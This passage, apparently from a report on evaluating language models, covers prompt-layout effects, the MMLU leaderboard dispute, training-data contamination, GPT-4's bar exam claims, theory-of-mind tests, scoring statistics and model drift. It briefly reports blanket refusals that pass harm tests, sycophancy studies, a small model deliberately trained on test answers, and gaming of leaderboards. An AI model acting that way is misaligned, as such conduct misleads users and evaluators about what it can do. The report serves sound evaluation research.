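| The same, corrected for how probable the option is by itself | 58.6% | 55.8% |
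| All options in one prompt | 30.9% | 69.6% |

An evaluator who used either kind of separate prompt would have called the two models about equal, while one who used the exam layout would have put Anthropic's model 39 points ahead. With each model's best layout, the gap is 11 points. Liang and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that testing models under identical conditions is always fair.

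The wording around a question also affected scores. On search queries paired with a passage to read, Anthropic's model reached 67.3% with one version of the instructions, while the same version cut BLOOM's score from around 60% to 8.5%. The choice of solved examples usually made less difference. For 24 of 28 models, the typical gap between the best and worst of three sets was under three points, but OpenAI's davinci scored 37.6% with one set on those search queries and 63.6% with another.

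Outsiders with only black-box access can easily check how much a score depends on layout by running the test in several layouts and reporting the range of scores. When comparing two published scores, readers should look for the exact prompts and, if the developers did not publish them, treat small differences as uninformative.

### Why LLaMA had two very different MMLU scores

In June 2023, a public dispute showed that the scoring program could matter as much as the layout. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ranked models on its Open LLM Leaderboard. Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates, ranked above Meta's LLaMA. LLaMA's MMLU score on the leaderboard was far below the one in Meta's paper. Analytics India Magazine reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was among those who questioned the ranking.

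Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the use of three different programs for running MMLU. All three used the same questions and gave the model five solved examples. They laid out the prompts slightly differently and had very different rules for what counted as the model's answer.

The original program, from the University of California, Berkeley, compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable as the model's answer. HELM had the model generate its most probable next token and marked the answer wrong unless that token was the correct letter. Suppose the right answer is B, and the model gives a probability of 30% to the word "The", 25% to B and less to the other letters. The Berkeley program would mark the answer correct because B is the most probable of the four letters, but HELM would mark it wrong because the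 model would have written "The".

The early 2023 version of EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used, scored each complete answer (the letter and the text after it) by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Every extra token lowers the total, so long answers are at a disadvantage unless the tester divides by the number of tokens. For example, a two-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total of −1.39, and a six-token answer with 0.7 per token has a total of −2.14. The short answer ranks higher on these totals, but dividing by the number of tokens puts the long answer ahead, at −0.36 against −0.69.

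Hugging Face ran all three programs on the same models:

| Model | Berkeley program | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B scored at least six points higher than Falcon-40B in the Berkeley program and HELM, but four points lower in the Harness. EleutherAI's contributors then changed the Harness to match the Berkeley program, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard.

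That settled the ranking, but not which method is best. Hugging Face pointed out that comparing only the four letters gives the model a hint by ruling out every other reply, and that this may help weak models too much. Marking generated text comes closer to what a user sees, but it can mark a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing. Outsiders testing GPT-4 had to mark generated text because the API returned only text. They could not repeat the procedure OpenAI used to test GPT-4 on translated versions of MMLU, which took the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer.

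Developers also had a motive to pick the layout that suited their own model. *OLMES* (2024), a proposal for standard test conditions, suggests that this may have happened in some papers. It cites a Stanford exercise in which models with higher self-reported MMLU scores were more likely to score lower when Stanford tested them all the same way. The differences were mostly modest. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) shows Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model falling from 60.1% to 56.6% and Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn from 81.2% to 78.6%, while Meta's largest Llama 3 model barely changed. A published score was therefore usually a fair estimate of a model's performance on the benchmark, but a poor basis for ranking models with similar scores.

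### How developers looked for test questions in training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are published, so contamination is hard to avoid. The usual check is to look for overlap between the test and the training text, remove matching questions from the test and recalculate the score.

OpenAI had checked whether GPT-3's training data contained benchmark questions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, describes both false alarms and real contamination. In a test of unscrambling words, the matches were mostly trivial cases, such as palindromes ("kayak"). But 132 questions from a test of pronouns were in the training data, in a different format. Several sets of Wikipedia text were so thoroughly contaminated that OpenAI dropped the results.

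For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from both the test questions and the training text. It then took three random extracts of 50 characters from each question and searched for them in the training text. If any extract matched, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated.

This method can miss many copied questions. If a website had reprinted a question with one word changed in every 40 characters, no extract would match. The method can also miss partial copies. If 300 consecutive characters of a 600-character question are in the training data, a random extract falls entirely within them about 46% of the time, so all three extracts would miss them about 16% of the time. The check can also raise false alarms because it ignores the answers. For example, a reading passage may be in the training data without the examiner's question about it. OpenAI acknowledged both kinds of error and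 said that it had not checked the much smaller set of data used for RLHF.

In the search, OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and it left the benchmark out of its results. It disclosed this in a footnote but did not name the affected tasks, so an outsider who ran BIG-bench on GPT-4 could not have known which scores to discard.

OpenAI estimated contamination on other benchmarks at about 0.6% for MMLU and 21% for DROP, a reading test. It found matches in the training data for 25% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but removing them lowered GPT-4's score only from 67.0% to 65.6%. OpenAI had also deliberately trained GPT-4 on some of GSM-8K's practice problems, and when it checked for the test problems, it found about 1% of them. It advised readers to treat GPT-4's GSM-8K score of 92.0% as something between a true few-shot result and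 the result of training for the test.

All of these figures come from the developer. Nobody can run an overlap check without the training text, and OpenAI kept GPT-4's secret.

### The dispute over GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI's most widely reported claim was that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. Critics questioned whether the exam questions were in its training data and whether the comparison with human test takers was fair.

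OpenAI took its exams from recent official papers or from practice books published for 2022 and 2023, and ran the overlap check on them. For each exam, it calculated a score with and without the matching questions and reported the lower one. The bar exam had no matches. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, 39 of the 100 multiple-choice questions matched. GPT-4 got 64.1% of those right and 83.6% of the rest, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. On the English literature exam for American schools, it scored 75.6% on the matching multiple-choice questions and 60.0% on the others, though only ten questions did not match. Across all the exams, removing the matches raised scores about as often as it lowered them, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect.

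Critics replied that outsiders had to take this on trust. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, argues that judging the bar exam result requires knowledge of the training data and methods, which OpenAI withheld for competitive reasons. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study that trained smaller models on bar exam questions, likewise says that nobody can independently verify the claim of no contamination. These objections leave the result unconfirmed but don't show that it is wrong. OpenAI's figures are decent evidence against widespread copying of exact text, but much weaker evidence against reworded questions, which the method was likely to miss.

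Outsiders could more easily examine whether the comparison was fair, because that depended on public data about human candidates. GPT-4's 90th percentile came from a conversion based on February sittings in Illinois. Martínez (2023), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, pointed out that many February candidates have already failed in July and score well below average. He put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on essays when compared with a recent July sitting. Among first-time takers, he estimated the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on essays.

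The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected this conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. But Martínez's objection did not depend on GPT-4 having a lower score. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* notes that he confirmed its score of 75.7% on the multiple-choice part. Readers of the original claim could usefully check who was in the comparison group, since a percentile changes with the candidates even though the standard for passing is fixed.

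### What outsiders could check without the training data

Outsiders could still look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The researchers searched the web for the problems and gave the model the beginning of each one to see if it would complete the text from memory. Both checks suggested only about 6% of the problems were contaminated.

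The researchers also compared GPT-4's scores on old and new questions. It scored 0.338 on the 2023 exam, which was too recent to be in the training data, and 0.396 on the older exams. They took this as a sign that contamination was low, noting that some of the earlier exams were easier. Because the two sets of questions differed in difficulty, the gap could still include a small effect of memorisation.

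The completion test is better at proving contamination than at ruling it out. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) cites work in which ChatGPT reproduced portions of popular benchmarks, which is strong evidence that it had trained on them. A model that fails to reproduce a question may still have trained on it and memorized the answer. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), which pools such findings from researchers, lists reported contamination of GPT-3.5 with MMLU, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, all core scenarios in HELM.

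### When a good score measured the wrong thing

A model can get a good score legitimately and still lack the quality the test is meant to measure. Psychologists face this problem with questionnaires, and use the term construct validity for how well a measurement reflects the trait it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies the idea to benchmarks. Kearns points out that policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, and that a mathematics benchmark is useful to them only as evidence of that.

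Anthropic ran into this problem with BBQ, the test of social stereotypes. BBQ's bias score runs from −1, for answers that strongly contradict stereotypes, to 1, for answers that strongly follow them, and 0 means no bias. A model that gives neither kind of answer scores 0 but is useless. Some of Anthropic's models scored 0 because they were not answering the questions. The result looked like progress until one of BBQ's creators, who worked at the company, asked whether anyone had checked that the models were answering.

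Eight people had spent six months on BBQ, about two years of labour in total, so it was not careless work. The mistake was to read the bias score alone, and the remedy is to also report how many questions the model answered and how many it got right.

Comparing scores with chance also makes HELM's BBQ results harder to interpret. Guessing among BBQ's three options would give an accuracy of about 33%, and only three of the 30 models scored above 40%. The bias scores of the other 27 may partly reflect a failure to understand the questions. Tests of harmful output have a similar weakness, because a chatbot that refuses every request will pass.

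Errors in a test are a simpler threat to validity. Anthropic found MMLU questions with the wrong answer marked as correct, and others that had no answer. A model that always answered correctly would score below 100% on such a test, so small differences near the top of the scale mean little. Reading a sample of the questions and the model's replies takes an outsider a few hours and can reveal both kinds of error.

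The bar exam was designed for people, whose ability to pass usually comes with other abilities that a lawyer needs. *Caveat Lector* calls GPT-4's performance impressive, since part of the exam involves drafting memos on complex cases, but doubts that passing it once shows much about how the model would handle a client's real problem. To find out, a government would have to test the model on the legal work the government has in mind.

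### Were sudden jumps in ability an effect of the metric?

Researchers also used benchmark scores to argue about whether anyone could predict what larger models would do. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had argued that some abilities, which researchers called emergent, are missing from small models and appear unpredictably once models pass a certain size. If they were right, tests of current models would give a government little warning about the next ones. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the choice of metric could produce these sudden jumps in measured ability.

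Their argument can be illustrated with a task whose answer is ten tokens long, where the marker gives credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is p¹⁰. Suppose that five models of increasing size have values of p that rise in equal steps:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
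|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

On a test of 100 questions, the two smallest models would probably score zero or one, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly in the larger ones. A metric that gave credit for each correct token would show steady improvement.

This arithmetic shows how a false jump can arise, but some reported jumps may have been real. Sometimes the all-or-nothing score is also the one that matters. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, so its user would see a sudden change even if the model's underlying skill had grown smoothly.

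OpenAI's work on GPT-4 supports part of each position. Before training ended, it predicted GPT-4's results on most of HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It used this relationship:

−E[log(pass rate)] = α × C^(−k)

Here C is the computing power used in training, E is the average over a set of problems, and α and k are positive constants estimated from the smaller models. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so progress is visible even while a model still fails on almost every attempt. The predictions were accurate for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

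However, OpenAI had to leave out the 15 hardest problems and use only those that every model could solve at least once in many attempts. The method therefore can't predict performance on tasks where small models never succeed, and a surprise would be most serious on those tasks. OpenAI also found a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, and conceded that some abilities remain hard to predict.

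The dispute continued into 2025, when Kearns listed the choice of metric among the causes of conflicting accounts of emergence. Outsiders therefore had reason to distrust a score of zero. Giving partial credit, or asking each question many times, could show whether a model was close to succeeding.

### Which worries later work confirmed

Later work confirmed that public benchmarks become too easy and leak into training data. Hugging Face replaced the tests on its leaderboard after about a year. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had reached the human baseline on MMLU and HellaSwag, and that some newer models showed signs of having been trained on benchmark questions or very similar data.

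Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, tested how far deliberate cheating could go. They trained small, old models, with fewer than 250 million parameters, on the published test questions of HELM Lite. A 69-million-parameter model trained on nine of the ten scenarios scored 88.5% on MMLU, above the 80.9% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on the leaderboard in May 2025. It also beat the leading model on each of the other eight scenarios. On OpenBookQA, the tenth scenario, which was held back from training, it scored 0%. Guessing would have earned about 25%, so the model had not learned how to answer multiple-choice questions in general.

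The experiment shows that a high score on a public test cannot by itself rule out memorisation, even when the score covers nine subjects. It also supports the check that the Indian exam researchers used in 2023, since a comparison with unseen questions exposed the cheating immediately. The experiment was designed as a worst case, and it is not evidence that any company trained on test answers in this way.

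Later studies supported the worry about prompts too. Kearns cites several from 2024 and 2025 in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, changed scores drastically. He also describes how selective reporting of results for commercial models, a kind of gaming that requires no leaked questions, had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard.

To study construct validity, Kearns analysed many models' results on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. He used a standard method from psychology, which looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain the pattern of scores across many tests. The main "ability" it found appeared to be little more than the size of the model. He then built a statistical model that accounts for size separately and allows for errors in each test. It predicted results on unseen tasks better than a rival method that estimates abilities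 from benchmark scores instead of size. This is early evidence, from a master's thesis that draws on one leaderboard, but it is a reason for caution about the profiles of separate skills that benchmark suites seem to offer. A model may score well on both "reasoning" and "knowledge" because it is large.

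## Designing original tests through a commercial API

In early 2023, an outsider with an API key could test a model by writing new questions, sending them to the model with a short program and marking the replies. A benefits office, for example, could check whether a chatbot would advise its claimants correctly, which it could not learn from a public benchmark. New questions are also less likely to have appeared in the model's training data.

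### From a claim to a set of questions

A test needs a claim that the results could contradict. "GPT-4 understands housing benefit" is too vague. A better claim specifies a version, a kind of question and a pass mark, such as "The June 2023 version of GPT-4, at its normal settings, correctly answers at least 90% of the eligibility questions the office receives."

The tester then collects or writes questions of that kind, and experts agree on the answers before anyone sees the model's. Some questions should be controls, near-copies of other questions with one detail changed so that the right answer is different. Suppose two claimants are identical except that one has savings below the limit and the other above it. A model that answers "eligible" both times has ignored the savings, so its correct answer to the first question is weak evidence that it can judge eligibility.

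Before the main run, the tester writes down the marking rule, the exact name of the model version, the prompt and the settings. The program asks each question in a new conversation so earlier answers cannot influence later ones. It repeats each question several times and saves every reply with its date. The tester then reports the score with a margin of error and publishes the prompts and replies so others can check the marking.

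### A theory-of-mind test and its missing controls

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) followed most of these steps but left out an important control. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Psychologists test it in children with false-belief tasks, in which a character believes something the child knows is false.

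The models might have seen the classic tasks in training, so research assistants who did not know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote 40 new ones. In half of them, a container has a misleading label. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label but cannot see inside. In the other half, someone moves an object while another character is away. In one task, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box.

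Each task came in two versions with the correct and incorrect answers swapped, and each version had three questions, one about the facts and two about the character's belief. A model had to answer all six questions correctly to solve the task. Random guessing between the two options would solve one task in 64. Kosinski set the temperature to 0 and reset the model after every question. He also shuffled the words of the cat story in 10,000 ways. The best model solved only 11% of the shuffled versions, so it was not relying on word counts alone.

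That model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, solved 93% of the tasks, a score Kosinski compared to that of nine-year-olds. Its predecessor from January 2022 solved 70%, and BLOOM solved about 30%.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, used the same procedure on altered versions of the two example stories. Each change was small but should have changed the answer:

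| Change to the story | Expected answer | Model's answer and its probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate, 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Not chocolate | Chocolate, 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her what is inside | Popcorn | Chocolate, 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate, 87% |
| The box and the other container, now a glass chest, are transparent | Box | Chest, 94% |
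| The cat sits on the containers and John looks around the room | Box | Basket, 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | Box | Basket, 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | Basket, 99% |

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. A machine that answers 100 simple multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261 would score above 99%, even though it has not learned to multiply.

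Ullman's results are strong evidence against a general ability to track beliefs, but he chose which examples to report, so they don't show how often the model fails. Some of the altered stories are also unclear. The phone-call version still ends with the statement that John does not know what happened while he was away, which could mislead a careful human reader. Ullman acknowledged that the error with the cat on top of the containers might reflect poor understanding of the scene rather than of beliefs. He also corrected one result after finding that a stray double space in his prompt had changed the model's answer.

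Kosinski's early tasks were all about characters with false beliefs, so a model could do well by always giving the answer typical of such stories. In March 2023, Kosinski reported scores of 90% for text-davinci-003 and 95% for GPT-4. By November, *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) had added to each task three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true. Text-davinci-003 solved 20% of these tasks, and the June version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds.

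Some of the fall came from stricter marking. Counting reversed versions, each task now had eight stories instead of two, and *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), the journal version, confirms that a model had to get all eight right. If text-davinci-003 had handled the new stories as well as the old ones, and its mistakes were independent, its score would have dropped from 93% to about 75% (0.93⁴). The drop to 20% suggests that it did much worse on stories where the character's belief was true.

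Controls can also show that a later model's apparent success is false. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people. Meta's LLaMA2 beat the human participants at recognising faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. When the researchers varied how likely the speaker was to know the relevant fact, they found that LLaMA2's advantage was not real. The model may have been biased towards answering that the speaker did not know. GPT-4 did poorly on the original questions because it was reluctant to commit to an answer, not because it failed to draw the inference.

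Even when a model passes well-controlled tasks, it can be unclear what the model has learned. Kosinski had presented a choice between accepting that these models have theory of mind and rejecting the tests psychologists use on children. Ullman rejected this choice, arguing that a test can be valid for people and still be weak evidence about a machine, because we have reason to think the machine reaches its answers differently. A government can avoid much of this dispute by making a narrower claim, such as that the model answers a certain kind of question correctly.

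### What the APIs let a tester control

ChatGPT had no API until March 2023, so anyone who tested it in its first three months had to paste each question into the chat page and copy the reply. At a minute per question, asking 300 questions ten times each would take 50 hours.

The APIs differed in how much control and information they gave. Bucknall and Trager catalogued their features as of 10 August 2023:

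| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts by program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sampling controls | Temperature and top-p; can make chosen tokens more or less likely and penalise repetition | Temperature, top-k and top-p | Top-k and top-p |
| Log-probabilities | Up to five most likely tokens, on some models | No | No |
| Fine-tuning | Base GPT-3 models only | Not as standard; customers could register interest | No |
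| Families of related models | GPT-3 in four sizes | Claude 2 and the smaller Claude Instant | No |
| Inspecting or changing the model's internals | No | No | No |
| Training data, or details of the model's design | No | No | No |

Top-k and top-p restrict which tokens the program can choose. If four possible tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, a top-k of 3 removes the last one. A top-p of 0.8 keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total of at least 80%, which here are the first two. Both settings remove rare replies, so a tester looking for rare failures should leave them off or match the settings of the product that people will use.

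None of the three companies' main chat models returned probabilities. Kosinski and Ullman could publish probabilities because they used text-davinci-003, an older kind of model that continued a piece of text instead of holding a conversation. For chat models, evaluators can estimate probabilities roughly by asking the same question repeatedly. If 14 of 20 replies are "chocolate", the estimate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

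At a temperature of 0, repeating a question reveals little because the replies will be almost identical, though Kosinski noted that slight differences can remain. This consistency makes a study easier to repeat, but it can hide failures. If a model gives dangerous advice in 5% of its replies to a question at its normal temperature, a test at temperature 0 will probably miss this, whereas 20 replies at the normal temperature have a 64% chance of including at least one failure.

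### How many questions, and how many repeats

A score from a limited number of questions is an estimate, and its margin of error depends on how many there are. For a share p of correct answers to n independent questions, the usual 95% margin is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a tester drew many new sets of questions in the same way, about 95% of the ranges calculated with this formula would contain the model's true rate. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right has a margin of 9 points, so its true rate could plausibly be between 61% and 79%. With 700 of 1,000, the margin is about 3 points. Cutting the margin to a third takes roughly nine times as many questions. Kosinski's 93% score (37 of 40 tasks) has a margin of about 8 points. More tasks of the same kind would have narrowed the margin but not supplied the missing controls.

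When a test finds no failures, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. The tester should instead ask how high the failure rate r could be without making a clean result very unlikely:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 independent trials, r is about 1%. A model that fails once in every hundred replies would still pass 300 trials in a row about 5% of the time. If the public had a million conversations a month with that model, it would fail 10,000 times.

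Replies to the same question are not independent trials, because a model that can answer a question once will often answer it every time. If a test asks 30 questions ten times each and the ten replies always agree, the 300 replies amount to only 30 independent results. A model that passes all of them could still have a failure rate of about 10%. Repeats measure how consistently the model answers a question, but evaluators should usually spend their budget on new questions first, because those show how far the result applies beyond the questions already asked.

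Testers comparing two models should give both the same questions, because they can then ignore those that both get right or both get wrong. Suppose model A scores 70 out of 100 and model B scores 60. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of 13 points, so it could be chance. But if A alone was right on 14 questions and B alone on four, the margin shrinks to about 8 points, and A is probably better.

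### Ways of marking the replies

The cheapest way to grade replies is to have a program compare each one with the correct answer. This works well for numbers, dates and multiple-choice letters, and identical replies always get the same mark. But the program can mark a correct reply wrong if its form is unexpected, such as "the last day of April" instead of "30 April", so the tester should read a sample of the replies marked wrong.

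Advice, summaries and other free text usually need human raters. They should not know which model wrote a reply, and at least two people should mark some of the same replies. The share on which they agree can be misleading, because raters who pass most replies will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

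If two raters each pass 80% of the replies, they would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 85%, κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.53. A low κ often means the marking rule is unclear. Two raters spending a minute each on 3,000 replies would need 100 hours in total, so human marking can easily cost more than the API.

People often find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to give one reply a mark. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, announced a public website based on this idea on 3 May. A visitor asks a question, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Elo system from chess:

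E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

R(A) and R(B) are the models' ratings, and E(A) is the expected share of wins for A. A model rated 1,100 should beat one rated 1,000 in 64% of votes. After each vote, the program raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, and an unexpected win changes the ratings more than an expected one.

Chatbot Arena's first ranking contained open models, and the leader was a version of Vicuna, which the organisers had built. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, added GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude within a week, according to its *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023). LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) reports that by 22 May the site had collected 27,000 votes and GPT-4 was first.

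Elo ratings depend on the order in which the votes arrive, which makes sense for a chess player who improves but not for a fixed AI model. In December, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch from Elo to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that fits ratings to all the votes together. The ratings became much more stable, and LMSYS could give each one a confidence interval.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters, though this evidence comes from the site's own organisers. The votes also depend on what visitors choose to ask. A benefits office could run the same kind of comparison with its own questions and staff. It would learn which model its staff prefer, but would need to check accuracy separately because a fluent wrong answer can win a vote.

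A model can replace the human raters. The tester gives it the question, one or two replies and a marking rule, and asks it to judge the replies. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared model judgments with the preferences of 58 experts and thousands of website visitors. Strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. If chance agreement on a choice between two replies is 50%, 80% agreement corresponds to a κ of about 0.6.

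A judge that agrees with people's preferences may still miss errors. *JudgeBench* (2024) later tested judges on difficult pairs of replies. When prompted to write its own answer first, GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, picked the better reply in 57% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. By 2026, researchers had trained many specialised judges, but *FairJudge* (2026) still lists robustness and generalisation among the method's open challenges.

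A model judge is most useful for large volumes of fairly easy marking. The tester should have people mark a random sample of the same replies and report how often they agree with the judge. If the judge compares pairs of replies, showing it each pair in both orders reveals whether it favours whichever comes first.

### Letting a model write the test

Testers could also have a model write the questions, as in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., December 2022), one of the example papers in Bucknall and Trager's catalogue. This approach suits testing behaviour, such as whether a model changes its answer to please the user, because a tester can describe the behaviour and ask for hundreds of situations in which it might appear.

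Using a model to write test questions costs little, but the questions need checking. A model may write the same question many times with different names, so 1,000 items may contain little more information than 100. If the model being tested wrote the questions, it may also have left out situations it handles badly. A person can check the questions by reading a random sample. If 10 of 200 sampled items are faulty, the error rate for the whole set is about 5%, give or take 3 points.

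When test items share a template, any quirk in it affects all of them. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to give in to the user, by having the user dispute a model's answer. The models gave in whether the objection was strong or weak, so the behaviour was real. But one untested detail of the template could determine which model appeared more sycophantic. Evaluators can address this by trying several templates, as with benchmark layouts.

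### Did GPT-4 get worse between March and June?

An API test measures a model as it is on the day of the test, and the company can change the model afterward. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both of which OpenAI kept available. In the first version of the study, published in July, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had declined, and the result seemed to confirm it.

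But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a second test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always classified them as prime, and the June version almost never did. The newsletter argued from these results that GPT-4 had changed its usual guess and that neither version could reliably identify primes.

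Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. They also compared a plain question with one that asked the model to reason step by step:

| Model version | Correct without step-by-step instruction | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% |

GPT-4's score still fell by 33 points, far too much to be chance on 1,000 questions. However, the new numbers were a weak control. Chen and colleagues picked them at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5 and so are obviously not prime. A model that answered "not prime" for those endings and "prime" for everything else would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. AI as Normal Technology had avoided this shortcut by using only numbers with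 no factor below 30.

The two sides also interpreted GPT-4's written reasoning differently. For 19,997, the March version listed the primes that might divide it and then stated that none did. Chen and colleagues checked eight such replies by hand and judged the logic mostly sound, with some arithmetic errors. AI as Normal Technology objected that GPT-4 had never carried out the divisions, but conceded that the line between performing the check and pretending to perform it is unclear.

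Chen and colleagues also asked how many happy numbers lie in a short interval, which is harder to guess than a yes-or-no answer. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For 13, the sums are 1 + 9 = 10 and then 1 + 0 = 1. By June, GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 83.6% to 35.2%, and its average reply from 2,164 characters to 10. It usually gave only a number, despite the instruction to reason step by step.

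Without that instruction, GPT-4 was right about 27% of the time in March and 32% in June. The two versions therefore performed similarly when neither wrote out its working, which supports the view that GPT-4's behaviour had changed rather than its underlying capability. To find out whether the June version could still do the task, a tester would need a new prompt that made it write out its working again.

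AI as Normal Technology attributed the distinction between capability and behaviour to how companies build these models. Most capabilities come from the initial training, which is too expensive to repeat, while regular fine-tuning changes how and when the model uses them. For the benefits office, a change in behaviour can be as disruptive as a change in capability. The newsletter reports that the June GPT-4 added explanatory text around its code, and the original study counted such replies as failures because they would not run unedited. A person could ignore the extra text, but it might break an automated system.

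Between March and June, GPT-4 became better at questions that require combining several facts, but it answered fewer sensitive questions and gave opinions less often. An evaluation from March would therefore have been an unreliable guide to the model people used in June. An office that relies on a commercial model should keep a fixed set of private questions and rerun it after every update.

### The withdrawal of Codex

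Chen and colleagues could make their comparison only because OpenAI had kept the March version available. By contrast, Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, noted on 21 March that OpenAI was giving users of Codex, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for programming, three days' notice before ending access. Codex had been free to use during a test phase of more than a year.

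*OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, from AI Snake Oil, found 96 computer science papers with Codex in their abstracts and described this as an undercount. Once Codex was gone, nobody could rerun those experiments. A researcher who got a different result from another model could not tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differed. OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo as a replacement, but AI Snake Oil pointed out that it was worse than Codex in some settings.

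After criticism, OpenAI offered researchers access to Codex through an application form, for a limited but unspecified period. It provided fixed, dated versions of its newer models, but at the time it maintained each one for only three months. Academic peer review can easily take longer than that, so a reviewer might have been unable to repeat a test.

If evaluators save every prompt and reply, others can check the scores or apply a different scoring rule, as AI as Normal Technology did with Chen and colleagues' data, even if they can no longer query the same model. Running the same test on an open-weight model gives at least one result that others can reproduce in full.

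A product name is not enough to identify what a study tested. In 2025, OpenAI reused the name Codex for new coding tools. Chatbot Arena ranked GPT-4-0314 and GPT-4-0613, the March and June versions of GPT-4, as separate models.

### Fees and terms of service

Fees were rarely the main obstacle to a small test. A test with 300 questions, ten replies to each and 500 tokens per exchange would use 1.5 million tokens. That cost $3 at the March 2023 price of GPT-3.5 Turbo, or $30 at the 2 cents per thousand tokens that text-davinci-002 had cost. Larger studies, long documents and stronger models could cost far more. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), by Harrington and Vermeulen, reviewed six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that robust outside research could be expensive, though some companies offered subsidised access.

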